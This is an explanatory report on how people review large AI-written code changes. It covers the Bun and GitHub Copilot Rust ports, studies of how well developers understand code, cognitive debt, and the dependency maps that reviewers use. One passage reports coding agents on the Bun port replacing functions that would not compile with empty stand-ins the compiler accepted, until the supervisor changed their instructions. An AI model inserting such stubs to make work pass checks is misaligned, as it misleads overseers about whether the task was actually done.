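# Maps and Layered Summaries for Human Review of AI-Written Code and Safety Arguments

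## What does a human reviewer have to judge, and how much is there to read?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it takes effect. This person, the *reviewer*, decides whether to accept the change. Reviewers usually read a *diff*, the set of lines that the change adds, removes or alters, rather than the whole program. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, a programmer submits a diff as a *pull request*, a web page that shows the altered lines, the results of automatic tests and the discussion. Once a reviewer approves the pull request, someone merges it, making the change part of the program that everyone else on the project builds on.

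Organised code review is about fifty years old. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal inspection with assigned roles, checklists and a meeting. No code went forward until the team had verified every correction, and Fagan reported that inspections could catch up to 80% of errors before testing. Later researchers found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, which suggested the meeting was unnecessary. By the 2010s, review had mostly taken its current form, in which colleagues read a diff in a browser, each in their own time, and usually finish within a day.

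An approval is meant to establish that the change does what it should and breaks nothing else. It also implies that a second person now knows the code, and Kamalı and colleagues list sharing knowledge among the purposes of review, alongside finding defects. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) treats this shared knowledge as a lucky by-product. He argues that teams learned how their system fitted together by reading each other's diffs, and that they could keep up because a senior engineer read code faster than a junior engineer wrote it.

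Engineers face a similar judgement about arguments. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. For example, the makers of a hospital pump that delivers a drug into a vein might claim that it will not give an overdose, because the software refuses any dose above a limit and a nurse cannot switch the limit off by accident. Test results or analysis then support each of these two narrower claims. Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram. The reviewer, who may be a regulator, has to judge whether the narrower claims are enough to establish the main one, and whether the evidence supports them. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, such as the fact that every test of the pump used adult doses. Approval means accepting the risk in the setting that the case describes,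 so a pump approved for adult wards would need a new argument before a children's ward could use it.

### Comprehension and certification

*Comprehension* is knowing how and why a work functions, well enough to predict, question and change it. *Certification* is establishing that a work meets a stated requirement, using a check that need not involve understanding the work. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do or what a proof must show.

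A program can meet its specification and still be wrong. Suppose a shop wants a program that lists the day's orders by time, and the specification requires that no order be earlier than the one above it. The programmer stores each order under its time, to the second, and prints the orders in sequence. If two customers order in the same second, one order overwrites the other, and the overwritten order never gets shipped. The tests will pass unless someone thought to test that case. Even a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies each step of a logical argument, would succeed, because the list is in order for every possible input. The specification should also have required that every order appear. A person who understood how the program stores orders and knew a little about shops would probably have noticed the problem.

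Someone who knows a system thoroughly can still miss a wrong constant in a four-thousand-line file, while a mechanical check would find it immediately. When a colleague submitted a short diff, one careful reading gave the reviewer some understanding of the code and some assurance that it was correct, so there was little reason to ask which of the two an approval rested on. The distinction matters more when the diff is too long to read, because a team can keep certifying its software while losing its understanding of it. This loss is known as *cognitive debt*.

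Several aids are supposed to help people review work of that length. A *dependency map* is a picture or table that shows the parts of a work and which parts rely on which. A *layered summary* describes one work at several levels, from a short overview down to the full text, with each level linked to the one below. *Adjustable detail* lets the reader choose how much of each part to see. To test whether an aid makes a difference, experimenters can plant faults, called *seeded defects*, in the material and count how many people find them.

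### Two rewrites and how people reviewed them

Two projects from 2026 give an idea of how much a reviewer may have to read. The first is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes and memory leaks, so he decided to translate it from Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model, Claude. He is therefore an interested party, though his account is unusually frank about what went wrong.

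Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The port took 11 days in May, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The merged diff added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 at list prices and guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Most of the reviewing was automatic. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code. At least two others then received the diff without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy applied the corrections. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would release it a moment later, but Rust released it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy caught the error from the diff. Sumner merged the port after it had also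 passed Bun's entire existing test suite on every platform, with no test skipped or deleted. The suite makes about 1.39 million checks on Linux.

Sumner mostly watched the agents' output, checked that the reviewing copies caught real discrepancies between the old code and the new, and read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and the Rust side by side. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions and left the code to the agents. For instance, when the agents had to get every part of the program to compile, they began replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and within a few hours the stand-ins stopped appearing.

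Nineteen known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) got through all of this. The most instructive one came from a single assertion, a line stating something that ought to be true at that point in a program. In the Zig version, an assertion is an ordinary function, so the computer always runs the code inside its brackets. The Rust counterpart that Claude chose, `debug_assert!`, is left out of release builds along with everything inside the brackets. This assertion contained a step that the program needed, adding a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. The step ran in debug builds but was missing from release builds, which broke page refreshing for some projects. Like the shop's missing parcel, the error got past the tests, and two AI reviewers had also gone over the code. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, so a person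 comparing them would have needed to know that release builds drop the code inside `debug_assert!`.

Still, 19 regressions is a small number for a million lines. Sumner has fixed all of them, and counts 128 older bugs that the new version removes. A port is close to the best case for certification, so AI-written code in general can't be expected to do as well. The old program serves as a very detailed specification, and Bun's tests are in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they applied to the new version unchanged. The new code also took less work to understand, because the Rust follows the Zig almost line for line. Sumner argues that anyone who understands the old code understands the new. People gained that understanding over years of writing the program by hand, which nobody has done for software that agents build from nothing.

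The second project is GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, which handles the agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. The new version is 800,000 lines of production Rust, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) by Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove the work. Coding agents wrote most of it, for roughly $120,000. The team migrated piece by piece while continuing to ship releases. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. Colleagues reviewed the work and built some of the connecting code, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), although GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. According to the same article,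 no human read all 800,000 lines.

Other companies are also rewriting large programs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Bun, GitHub, Shopify, X and Discord.

### How long the reading would take

At an illustrative 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,780 hours, or 45 forty-hour weeks, to read the 535,000 lines of the original Bun. This is the lowest relevant figure, since the pull request contained nearly twice as many lines.

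| Text to read | Lines | Hours at 300 lines an hour | Weeks at 300 an hour | Weeks at 500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, original Zig | 535,000 | 1,780 | 45 | 27 |
| Bun, lines the diff added | 1,009,000 | 3,360 | 84 | 50 |
| GitHub's Copilot port | 800,000 | 2,670 | 67 | 40 |

The faster rate in the last column comes from a 2006 study of code review at Cisco, published by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. The study advised reviewers to stay below about 500 lines an hour, and to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, because they found fewer defects beyond those limits. It is twenty years old and covers changes that people wrote, and AI-written code may be quicker or slower to read. Even so, one person would have had to read at least ten times faster than this to get through Bun's diff in the time it took to produce.

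The pace matters as much as the total. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of writing produced more than four hours of reading. Finishing even the smaller Bun figure within the 11 days of the port would have taken about 20 people reading eight hours a day. GitHub's port was less extreme, because its 800,000 lines were spread over 14.5 weeks. That comes to about 184 hours of reading a week, which four or five full-time readers could manage, so a large company could have paid people to read every line. The average pull request would still have taken a long time to review. If all the code passed through those 128 requests, each added more than 6,000 lines, or about 21 hours of reading.

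AI-written code can also come in changes small enough for a person to review. Microsoft tested Copilot's coding agent on .NET, its large and closely scrutinised programming platform. Over ten months, the agent opened 878 pull requests, and the maintainers merged 535 of them, which added more than 95,000 lines. The merged requests averaged under 200 added lines each, well within the old Cisco limit.

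Toolmakers have responded to the longer diffs by making them easier to display and by giving the first reading to AI, as Sumner did. GitHub rebuilt the diff view in its Copilot app so that it can open a million-line pull request, as Gimeno (2026) describes in *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app*, but a pull request of that size would still take 84 weeks to read. GitHub also tested AI review on a benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. Two models working together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs at a budget of $3 a review, against 61.3% for the best arrangement with a single model, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). That is impressive for a review that costs a few dollars and takes minutes, but it still misses about a third of the critical bugs.

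### What reviewers report

Many teams say that ordinary code review has fallen behind, though few face a million-line diff. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), published in November 2026, reports a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Among respondents, 45% said that review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, 67% said that pull requests have grown, and only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

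CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells AI code review as a remedy for a shortage of human reviewers. The answers are also opinions, and someone who is not "very confident" may still understand the code fairly well. The answers about what people do when they review are more informative. In Kerner's account, 82% say that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% say they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% say they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. That last group is certifying, while the 58% are somewhere in between and could well be missing a detail like Bun's assertion. In addition, 68% of respondents say that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look, and only 18% say that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

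Data on what developers actually did supports this, though it too comes from a vendor. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from light to heavy use of AI. The number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani cautions that Faros has a commercial interest, but finds this the hardest of its figures to dismiss because no one had decided to stop reviewing. The relative rise may start from a small base. But the volume of code is still growing, in some places very fast. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* reports that, according to Anthropic's engineers, the amount of code they merged per day grew tenfold during one five-month project.

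Most of the surveyed organisations could not say whether less thorough reading has let more faults through. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents report that their organisation tracks the defects that reach its users, while 30% report that it tracks how much AI it uses.

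## How well do people understand AI-written code with ordinary tools?

Seeded defects measure how well developers understand AI-written code more directly than surveys, which record how well developers think they understand it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) planted defects in code that the participants had produced themselves, partly by hand and partly with an AI chatbot. It also tested people on code that was new to them. The participants had only the code and a description of what it should do, so the results give a baseline for judging maps and summaries.

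### Finding faults in code you produced

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each got three small tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice from the customer type and order size. They wrote the code for one task by hand and for another with the chatbot. For the third, they only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which method. They ran hidden tests on the submitted code and sent it back if it failed.

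Participants had been told the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to memorise their code. The experimenter then introduced small faults that still let the code compile, such as adding one to a number, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. Each piece of code that a participant had produced contained four of these faults, and a ready-made solution to the third task contained five. Participants had to find them by reading the code, without running it or looking anything up.

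| | Written by hand | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per fault found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimates in the third row come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and each person's experience and skill. The difference between handwritten and chatbot code is only just significant (p = 0.043), while that between chatbot and unseen code is very clear. Nine participants said in interviews that generated code usually feels like unknown code. On average, though, people seem to have learned a good deal from prompting the chatbot and checking what it wrote.

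For tasks this small, the chatbot seems worth using. It cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and the later search for faults took only half a minute longer, though participants who had used the chatbot missed a few more faults. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who saw the tests pass and left the rest as "a problem for my future self". People who pasted the task description into the chat and kept most of the generated lines did worse in the search, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who rely heavily on a chatbot may differ in other ways.

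Participants had some idea of how well they understood their code. Each extra point they gave their own understanding on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault. This gives a little support to surveys like LeadDev's, which rely on developers' own judgement. Still, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood their handwritten code and their chatbot code equally well.

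It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from comprehension and how much from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code, against 34% for chatbot code. They searched for faults in the same session as the programming, so the gap could be quite different after six months.

The chatbot was also a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off. People had to copy its code into their files and often repair it, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself, which probably leaves the developer knowing less about the code. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

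The last column of the table is the closest match to reviewing a stranger's code. These participants knew that there were faults, had a clear description of the task and were reading a single short method, but they still missed a third of the faults. A working reviewer can run tests, which would catch many faults of this kind, but usually doesn't know whether there are any to find.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

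Company policies often tell reviewers to take extra care with AI-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how believing that AI wrote the code affects reviewers, separately from any real difference in the code. They took four Python files, averaging 77 lines, from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and Copilot, so people had written every line. They added faults and poor style, then presented the files as pull requests to 32 software professionals with an average of seven years' experience.

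In two of the four files, a comment attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had this comment for some reviewers but not for others. An eye tracker recorded how long a reviewer's gaze rested on each passage and how far it jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading.

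Reviewers looked longer at code with the label. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. It made almost no difference for very short passages. The length of the jumps didn't change. Many reviewers said afterwards that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only spent more time on it.

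That conclusion rests largely on one measure. A reviewer who reads a difficult condition three times and works out what it does may make the same short jumps as someone who reads it once. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more of the faults. It is unknown whether the label helped anyone find more faults in this study, because the researchers didn't count how many each participant found. They planted the faults to make the review realistic and told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

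The label may also have changed what some people looked for. In interviews, 12 of the 32 said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI tended to look for poor style, and those who distrusted it tended to look for logic errors.

Fourteen reviewers used the prompt. Some read it first to learn what the code was for. Others treated it as a requirement and repeatedly checked the code against it. This is a weak form of certification, because a one-line prompt is a poor specification. One engineer found that the prompt and the code didn't match and had to ask which one the author had intended.

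### When the reviewer also directed the AI

The reviewers in the eye-tracking study had not helped produce the code, whereas a developer who works with a coding agent often writes the request and then reviews the result. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied this second situation in workshops with 17 practitioners, in collaboration with JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

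A reviewer normally begins by working out what the author was trying to do. Heander and colleagues argue that this stage largely disappears when the reviewer directed the AI, because they already know the intent. At the end of the review, the developer may accept part of the change, ask for corrections and review the next version, perhaps several times, rather than approve or reject a finished change.

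Other parts of the job get harder. A colleague can explain why they chose one approach over another, but an AI model's explanation may be made up. Reviewers also learn which colleagues are careful and which parts of a system each one knows well. AI-written code looks equally sound whether it is well grounded or a guess, so reviewers have little reason to read one line more carefully than another. Heander and colleagues think this is why people fall back on reading everything.

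The participants sorted their difficulties into four groups and voted on how serious each was. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". However, the problem they raised most often was broken code, followed by code that did something other than what they had intended. Heander and colleagues set these two aside because they think better code generation should deal with them, but reviewers have to catch them until it does.

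Knowing the goal may help less than expected. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found faults about twice as fast in code they had produced with the chatbot as in unseen code, but they had directed the writing of only a single method. A developer who asks an agent for a change across ten files may know none of the choices the agent made. The developer also has nobody else to catch a mistake in the request. If the shop's programmer forgot to mention that two customers can order in the same second, they will probably forget it again when reviewing the code.

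### Cognitive debt

These studies used short pieces of code, but most software belongs to a system that a team has to keep changing for years. Naur's influential *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes what such a team needs to know. It argues that the main product of programming is the knowledge that programmers build up, and that documentation is secondary. Naur called this knowledge a *theory*, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how to fit in a new requirement without spoiling the design.

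Naur's best example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote a compiler that worked very well, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full code, extensive design notes and access to the first group. But in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, even though the existing structure, which the notes discussed at length, already offered a simple solution. The first group spotted the problem immediately each time. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

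Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running. He thought it "strictly impossible" for newcomers to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and advised them to throw the code away and solve the problem afresh. That is a very strong claim to base on a couple of cases from his own experience and that of people he knew. He also softened it, allowing that newcomers might, with some effort, arrive at a different theory. But the compiler case shows that people can have the right information in front of them and still fail to use it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a good enough summary will replace the author.

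Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, applies Naur's idea to AI in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026). She distinguishes cognitive debt, which belongs to the team as a whole, from *technical debt*, the accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change, and *intent debt*, the goals and reasons that nobody wrote down. A developer who writes code by hand, even bad code, has to form some picture of how it works. Accepting generated code doesn't require this, and because the code runs and passes its tests, the team may not notice the gap in its understanding.

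Storey describes a student team that got stuck around the eighth week of a course on starting a business. Simple changes kept breaking other parts of the program. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is only an anecdote, and student projects got stuck in this way long before AI.

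The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives better evidence for the mechanism, since people understood their chatbot code less well even though it passed the same tests. However, the experiment can't show that these gaps in understanding build up across a team. In an earlier blog post, Storey (2026) suggested that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. At Bun's pace, this would have required 20 or more full-time readers.

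### What developers say about it

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) collected 76 published pieces on the subject for *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, mostly articles by practitioners. The writers describe developers who can't explain code they merged, and reviews that have become shallower as the volume of code has grown. Several say the loss of understanding stays hidden until something breaks. One says a repair that would take ten minutes for someone who understood the system can take four hours when nobody does.

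The review describes the problem usefully but doesn't measure how common it is. Its search used phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so it was bound to find people who were worried. Publication peaked in the month after Storey's first post, which suggests that many of the writers were responding to the same idea. Storey also co-wrote the review. The review warns against treating the accounts as evidence about developers in general.

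People who build coding agents have good reason to speak well of them, so the problems they report are harder to dismiss. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 such people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed another 80 practitioners. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said agents had sped up their programming. One said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people "have started to give up" on reading them. Another knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt unable to stop and look for it.

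Storey emphasises cognitive debt that builds up unnoticed. Lyu and colleagues found people who knowingly put off understanding code because it worked and they were under pressure to deliver. Better ways of detecting cognitive debt wouldn't help such a team much. The team would need more time or a quicker way to understand the code.

### Can people recover the understanding later?

Some developers think the worry is overblown. Nobody ever understood all of a large system, and programmers have always relied on libraries they hadn't read. Storey accepts this, citing case studies from 1988, and says a team needs only enough shared understanding to change its system safely. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly define debt as existing only when people understand less than their work requires. A developer can therefore be ignorant of most of a system without harm if someone else on the team can fill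 the gap, but with AI-written code there may be no such person.

An agent builder interviewed by Lyu and colleagues compared today's distrust of AI-written code to the early distrust of compilers. Programmers used to check the machine code that compilers produced, but most eventually stopped. The comparison is limited because a compiler follows the exact rules of a programming language, and the programmer still understands the source code. A request in English leaves many decisions to the agent, and someone has to read the resulting code to know how the agent made them.

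Other critics say that cognitive debt is just the result of poor engineering, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent it. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made adding code so easy that even a disciplined team has to deliberately hold back for its understanding to keep up.

Some evidence suggests that people can catch up when they need to. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues found two-thirds of the faults in a method they had never seen, in about four minutes. Each fault took them roughly 2.7 times as long to find as in code they had written by hand, but the difference was less than a minute. Naur's second group also succeeded in extending the compiler, with help from the first. The design deteriorated later, when there was nobody to ask. A team whose agents write all its software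 may start out with no person to ask, though it can ask an AI to explain the code, as several writers in the review recommend. None of these studies measured how long teams take to recover their understanding of a large AI-written system, or how often they fail to.

The agent builder who drew the comparison with compilers would skip the recovery. A team would keep its specifications and tests, and have an agent regenerate the code for each change. This is close to Naur's advice to discard a dead program, and rewriting one is far cheaper now than it was in 1985. But Naur wanted the new team to gain a theory by solving the problem themselves. If an agent does the rewriting, the team gets a new program that it understands no better than the old one, and has to rely on the tests to check whether the program is right. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 67% of respondents rated regenerating the code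 effective. Only 54% said the same of handing maintenance back to AI, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices.

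## How is a dependency map of software made, and what does it miss?

A team that doesn't understand a program can still find out what its parts are and which parts rely on which. Software can extract this dependency map from a medium-sized program in seconds. A reviewer can then use the map to work out how far a change's effects might spread and which code is safe to leave unread.

### From source code to a map

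The mapmaker first chooses whether the map's parts will be functions (named pieces of code that each do one job), files, or modules (groups of files with a common purpose). A map of functions shows exactly which piece of code relies on which, but a large program has too many functions to draw. Modules are few enough to fit on a page, but an arrow between two of them may stand for one trivial call or for thousands.

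The next step is to extract the links. In *When Does the Dependency Graph Help Code-to-Architecture Mapping?*, Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) mapped ten open-source programs with a tool called Depends, which reads source code without running it. Depends recognises 12 kinds of link, such as one file importing another (declaring that it needs the other's code), calling one of its functions, or using one of its data types. Many of these links run between individual functions, so the researchers replaced each with a link between the files containing those functions, then merged duplicates. The finished map therefore records that one file calls another but not how often. The map of one version of the Chrome browser had 18,343 files and 284,435 links.

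Nobody can take in a map of that size, so the mapmaker has to group the files. They can be grouped by folder, or by an algorithm that looks for clusters of files with many links among themselves. But people who know a program often divide it up differently. In the ten programs, only 34% to 67% of links stayed inside a single module of the reference grouping, which was worked out with the developers for some programs. Grouping by hand is slow, and took about two years for Chrome.

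However, a small sample of hand-sorted files can be enough to sort most of the others automatically. Jabeen and colleagues gave a neural network the correct module for roughly 200 of Chrome's files. It typically placed 89.5% of the remaining files correctly, using the names in the code, the folders and the links. A simpler network that ignored the links placed 72.4% correctly.

### Graphs and matrices

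Suppose an online shop's software has seven modules. Web, which displays the pages, uses Auth (logins) and Billing. Auth uses Config (settings). Billing uses Ledger, which records payments, and Email, which sends receipts. Ledger uses Log, which keeps a history of events.

A graph of this program would have seven boxes, with an arrow from each module to the modules it uses. A *dependency matrix* shows the same information in a table with a row and a column for each module. A cross means the module in the row uses the module in the column.

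| | Web | Auth | Config | Billing | Email | Ledger | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | – | × | | × | | | |
| Auth | | – | × | | | | |
| Config | | | – | | | | |
| Billing | | | | – | × | × | |
| Email | | | | | – | | |
| Ledger | | | | | | – | × |
| Log | | | | | | | – |

All the crosses lie above the diagonal, so each module relies only on modules further down the list, and the program has layers. If Log also used Billing, then Billing, Ledger and Log would form a loop, in which a change to any one of them could affect the other two. Any ordering of the list would then leave at least one cross below the diagonal.

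CppDepend's *Keep Control Over Your AI Generated Code* recommends the matrix once a graph has dozens of boxes, because the arrows become impossible to follow. CppDepend sells software that draws both, but the advice seems sound, since a matrix has no arrows to cross. A graph can also stay readable by hiding most of its arrows. *ArchGraph*, a small online demonstration, stacks modules in layers and shows a module's links when the reader clicks on it. It marks any link that points up the stack as a violation.

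### What a change can affect

The *impact set* of a change to part c is c plus every part that uses c, directly or through other parts. To find the impact set of a change to Ledger, the reviewer reads down Ledger's column in the matrix and finds a cross in Billing's row. Billing's column has a cross in Web's row, and Web's column is empty. The impact set is therefore Ledger, Billing and Web, and the reviewer doesn't need to check the other four modules.

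Suppose that Email reads a database table that Ledger writes, so that receipts show the customer's balance. Neither module imports the other. Their only connection is the table's name, which appears as text in both, and a map built from imports doesn't show it. If a programmer changes Ledger to store amounts in cents instead of dollars, Email will send balances a hundred times too large. The true impact set has four modules, including Email, which the reviewer ruled out because of the map.

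Researchers score impact sets by how much they miss and how much people have to check. *DRILS* (2026), which applies the idea to written requirements, measures the share of truly affected items that a tool finds, and counts the size of the returned set against it. By these measures, the shop's import map finds 75% of the affected modules, and people have to check three modules out of seven. A tool that always returned the whole program would find 100%, but it would be useless because people would still have to check every module.

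Even with a perfect map, the impact set contains everything a change could affect, which is usually much more than it does affect. *SemanticForge* (2025) describes a system that follows long chains of links for changes to data types but assumes that changes to a function's inner workings often stay local. This made its impact sets 73% smaller on average. A reviewer should be more careful than that system, which was updating its own map of the code. For example, the amount could be a whole number both before and after the switch from dollars to cents, so the switch might alter only Ledger's inner workings, and the system's assumption could miss the effects on other code.

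### Why links go missing

A map can lack a link when the connection is through shared data, as in the shop. It can also lack one when a settings file names the module to load, because the link isn't in the code. The most studied cause is the dynamic call, where a program decides which function to call only while it is running.

*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a short example of a Java program that stores the word "Target" in a variable, asks Java to create an object of the type with that name, and then calls the object's `hello` function. A person can see where the call goes, but OPAL, a respected analysis tool, can follow such a request only when the name is written directly into it. OPAL therefore leaves the call off the map without warning. Rafieian and colleagues tested OPAL and two other widely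 used Java tools, and found 1,459 calls that happened when programs ran but were missing from the tools' maps.

A single missing link can hide a lot of code, because everything reachable only through that link disappears from the map too. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured this on asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. They mapped its 134 functions with an analysis tool called Joern and checked which ones the program could reach from its starting points. According to the map, 123 were unreachable, but 113 of those executed when the researchers ran the program.

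Restoring four links reconnected 50 of them. Three of the four had been missing because of how asciinema handles commands. It stores the code for "record" or "play" as a value and runs whichever one the user asks for, so the line that makes the call doesn't name the code it calls. An earlier team had mapped asciinema by hand, as part of a set of maps that took about ten hours per program, but that map missed links too. Of the 66 functions that both maps left unreachable, 57 did run.

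Asciinema is an unusually bad case. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose programs where Joern's map and the handmade one disagreed, and in the other program they ran, Joern wrongly ruled out 19 of 98 functions. They also cite broader measurements. Across 31 Java programs, the maps contained a median of 88% of the calls that researchers observed. Across 39 Python projects, the figure was 49%, though most of the missing calls went to Python's built-in types, which a reviewer would rarely need to trace. Static tools for Android missed 61% of the methods that ran.

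The causes also vary by language. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) points to implicit calls, which the system makes even though the program's own code doesn't contain them. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, 2022) found that the most common cause in JavaScript is code that works out a function's name while running. Even tools for the same language may make different assumptions about what a correct map would contain. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) compared four Java frameworks and concluded that their assumptions are incompatible.

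### What each kind of error costs

A missing link is dangerous because nothing prompts the reviewer to look for it. Security scanners, for example, use maps to discard warnings about code that can never run. In asciinema, filtering the scanner's warnings with Joern's map would have discarded five, all about functions that did run.

Spurious links mostly waste reviewers' time. If the shop's map wrongly showed Auth using Ledger, and Auth had 3,000 lines, a careful reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would spend ten hours reading Auth unnecessarily. A reviewer who meets many such links may also stop trusting the map. Spurious links can come from unused imports left in the code, or from a tool that can't determine which function a call refers to, so it links the call to every function with that name. Linking this broadly misses fewer real dependencies but adds more false ones. The extra reading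 is probably worthwhile for a safety-critical change, but not for a change to a button's colour.

Running the program, as Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski did, exposes real links that the map lacks, but only those that come up during the run. A tool can also warn reviewers where its map may be missing a link, though they still have to find the link themselves. Rafieian and colleagues had an AI agent trace missing calls to the lines of the analysis tools' code that were responsible, and insert warnings there. On programs that the agent hadn't seen, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the missing calls.

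### Maps inferred by a language model

A language model can read what ordinary analysis tools skip, such as database queries, settings files and comments. It might detect that Email's query names the table that Ledger writes. It can also group code by what the software does, such as all the code involved in a refund, even if that code is spread over several folders. However, it may leave out links or invent them.

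*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested this on three computer-generated programs of 27 to 30 files, whose true links were therefore known. About a third of the links didn't appear as imports. Six models and several simple algorithms could each take 20 actions, such as opening or searching a file, and had to report the links they found.

| Method | Share of reported links that were correct | Share of true links found |
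|---|---|---|
| Follow imports from file to file | 100% | 17% |
| Open files at random and list their imports | 100% | 37% |
| Read settings files, then follow imports | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% | 60% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect the limit on actions, because even the best models opened only about half the files. The results for each kind of link are more informative. Both models in the table found every link that ran through a settings file, but they did much worse on links where one module's output fed another, the closest match to Email and Ledger. GPT-5.3-Codex found 31% of these and Claude found none. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found half of them but did badly overall.

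Sapunov examined 40 false links from Gemini 2.5 Flash and judged only two to be true hallucinations. In 45% of cases, the model had confused the type of link, for example by also listing an import as a call, which would do a reviewer little harm. The exact scores matter less than the pattern because each model was run only once on each program and current models are stronger.

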